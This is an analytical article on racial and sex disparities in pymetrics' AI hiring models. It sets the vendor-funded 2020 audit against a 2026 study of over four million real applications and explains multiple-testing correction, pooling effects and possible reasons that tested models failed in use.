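| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No |
| Can faulty or rigged employee data get a biased model past the test? | Not in any of the auditors' attempts |
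| Can a careless or dishonest employee release an untested model? | The software allows it, but a second data scientist reviews each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the way staff prepare the data make the test misleading? | Not substantially |

To answer the question about rigged data, the auditors acted as an employer that wanted a biased model. They made up employee data in which, for example, white men were heavily overrepresented. The search either found a model that passed the test or found no such model.

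The question about data preparation concerned missing game results, which pymetrics replaced with the median across all players. Black players had more results missing, so the replacement affected them more. The auditors filled the gaps in the test data in six other ways and retested the company's chosen model. Each time, the model met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile.

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. The auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings, and they kept the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the published paper, which states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

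Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, but the audit excluded many things. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test groups defined by combinations of traits, such as Black women. They didn't check whether the games predict job performance, and they made no claims about models that pymetrics customized for particular clients. They also didn't audit the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants.

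The yearly checks matter because the auditors couldn't establish that the test set resembled the people who would apply. The set consisted of earlier applicants to pymetrics' clients who had chosen to fill in a demographic survey. The company gave the auditors an internal study suggesting that willingness to answer varied little between groups, but it didn't show whether applicants for past jobs resembled applicants for new ones. Balancing the test set gives each group enough people for a reliable pass rate, but it doesn't make the Black people in the set similar to the Black applicants for a particular job.

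The auditors considered the yearly checks a reasonable safeguard, since pymetrics said it would replace any model that failed them. In *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, pymetrics promises frequent checks after deployment because it recognizes that the applicant pool can strongly affect the results.

### The results for real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could not veto the findings. The researchers mainly studied whether reliance on one vendor gets the same people rejected repeatedly, but they also measured impact ratios.

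An applicant counted as selected if the model's score was above 0.5, which led to a recommendation, and as rejected otherwise. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at people the model hadn't recommended. A position showed "adverse impact" on a racial group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
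|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

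All the pooled ratios pass the four-fifths rule. The percentages of positions in the table are based only on the positions the researchers could test, which had at least 30 applicants of known race, not on all 1,746.

Most of the failing positions did not fail narrowly. If the models had recommended Black applicants at these positions as often as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of 29 percentage points. With a gap that size, the ratio between the two groups' selection rates would be 0.71 even if the most selected group had passed every time. For Asian applicants, the average gap was 25 points.

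Sex made much less difference. Only 1.75% of the positions tested showed adverse impact on women, and 0.1% on men. The results look worse for combinations of sex and race, which the 2020 audit left out. Of the applications from Black women, 44% went to positions that had an adverse impact on them. That figure comes from comparing Black women with the combination of sex and race that had the highest selection rate, which is usually a harder standard to meet.

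A low ratio doesn't establish that an employer broke the law. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country, so US law may not cover many of these positions. The data also contain no measure of job performance, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models picked good candidates or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

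### Multiple tests and missing answers

Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, about 39 of 772 tests would show a significant gap by chance even if no model favored anyone. The researchers reduced these false alarms by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the tests' p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if only chance were at work.

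The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, which is its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that result and every one ranked above it. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented set of ten tests:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
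| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 | No |

All five would count as significant if each were the only test. If the other five p-values are well above 0.05, three results survive.

The method is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of accepted results. If that rate holds for the positions with ratios below 0.8, about four of the 82 would be false alarms. An accepted result is evidence of some gap, but the underlying ratio could still be slightly above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected counts may be just as relevant to law enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate the employers whose positions look worst.

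A bigger limitation is that about 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. The researchers didn't guess the missing races, so they could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

They expect their figures to understate the total, since the figures leave out affected applicants who didn't give their race and positions with too little data. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the ratio at any one position could be too high or too low, as in New York's audits.

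### How pooling hides a disparity

Researchers at pymetrics had previously published an analysis that found no disparities large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. They had pooled the applications for all positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the effect with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With numbers added, it might look like this:

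| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled rates are both 50%.

Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, called a similar example "roughly the pattern we found" in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*. The counts suggest that the main cause was simpler. If the models had strongly favored Black applicants for some jobs and white applicants for others, many positions should have shown adverse impact on white applicants, but only four did.

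Pooling the results averaged large gaps at some positions with small ones at others. A 29-point gap affecting about a quarter of Black applicants' applications lowers their overall selection rate by about 7 points. That is enough to account for the whole pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants, yet the pooled ratio is still 0.90.

Averaging within a type of work can also hide the disparity. In business and financial jobs, 13.9% of the 115 positions tested showed adverse impact on Black applicants, but the average impact ratio for Black applicants in those jobs was 0.83.

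US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, as did pymetrics' own instructions. In the guide that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, staff are to start with the data for one position or location and repeat the test for each of the others. An employer that had seen only the vendor's pooled figures could not have known whether its own positions passed.

### Why a tested model might fail in use

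pymetrics said that every model it deployed had a ratio of at least 0.8 on the test set, yet 82 positions fell below that for Black applicants. Bana told Smith that the study contains "no causal evidence". Her guess is that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. People who have been poor may take fewer risks in a game that involves popping balloons, for example. She also notes that models learn from employers' existing workforces, which are often not diverse.

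Both explanations could account for a model that disadvantages Black applicants, but neither explains how that model passed the test. If Black and white players differ in the same way in the test set, the test should detect the effect. The auditors also tried to get a biased model past the test by using unrepresentative employee data, and failed.

The researchers applied the same cutoff of 0.5 to every position, so different cutoffs can't explain the measured gaps. This cutoff appears to match the lower of the two at which pymetrics tested its models. Some employers instead sorted applicants into three or five tiers, so the gaps their applicants faced may have been larger or smaller than those in the study, depending on which tiers the employer considered.

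Small samples probably explain only a few of the failures. Hispanic applicants submitted fewer applications than Black applicants, and the researchers tested nearly as many positions for them. Chance alone should therefore have produced similar numbers of failures for the two groups, but after the correction Hispanic applicants had six and Black applicants had 82.

Chance could also have affected pymetrics' own test. With 2,000 players in each group, a measured ratio of 0.82 is compatible with an underlying ratio from 0.76 to 0.88. The company also chose features using the same players, so models that passed would tend to look fairer than they were. These two effects might explain a ratio slightly below 0.8 in use, but not an average gap of 29 points.

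A difference between the test players and the applicants could produce a gap that large. Suppose a model passes 75% of recent graduates and 25% of everyone else, whatever their race. If half of the test players of each race are recent graduates, the model passes 50% of each race, and the ratio of pass rates is 1. Now suppose that 80% of white applicants for one job are recent graduates, but only 20% of Black applicants are. The model then passes 65% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.54. Demographic parity is guaranteed to carry over only if the distribution of features within each racial group stays the same, and in this example the share of recent graduates changed.

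The study's results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. That would require both each model's ratio on its test set and its ratio among applicants, and the researchers report only the ratio among applicants. They also can't confirm that every failing model had passed its test. The auditors saw seven completed projects, while the study's data include 555 models, some of which pymetrics may have customized or tested differently. A model that never passed would look the same in these results as one that passed but was then used on different applicants.

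The published analysis also doesn't show whether the models' fairness changed over time, because it combines all the applications for a position, even though the records date each one. A model that was fair in 2019 and very unfair in 2022 could have the same overall ratio as one that was moderately unfair throughout. The study also doesn't report whether pymetrics' yearly checks caught any of the failing models.

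Running all the models on the same group of people would help separate these causes. If a disparity remained, that would suggest the model caused it, and if it disappeared, that would suggest it came from differences in who applied. This test is feasible because the models always give the same score for the same gameplay. For the study, pymetrics ran 495 models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, but the researchers used the results to examine repeated rejections. If the sample had the same racial mix as the full data, only about 34 of the applicants were recorded as Black, too few for a reliable ratio.

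### The vendor's response

Harver, another hiring software company, acquired pymetrics in August 2022. Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Marketplace also could not reach pymetrics.

The company had earlier said publicly, in Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, that its assessments are "fair and unbiased". The summary relies on BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) and says the assessments "meet the required standards for fairness", although Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio.

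pymetrics' agreement with the researchers allowed the company to start fixing any problems before publication and to have the paper describe those efforts. The published paper describes none.
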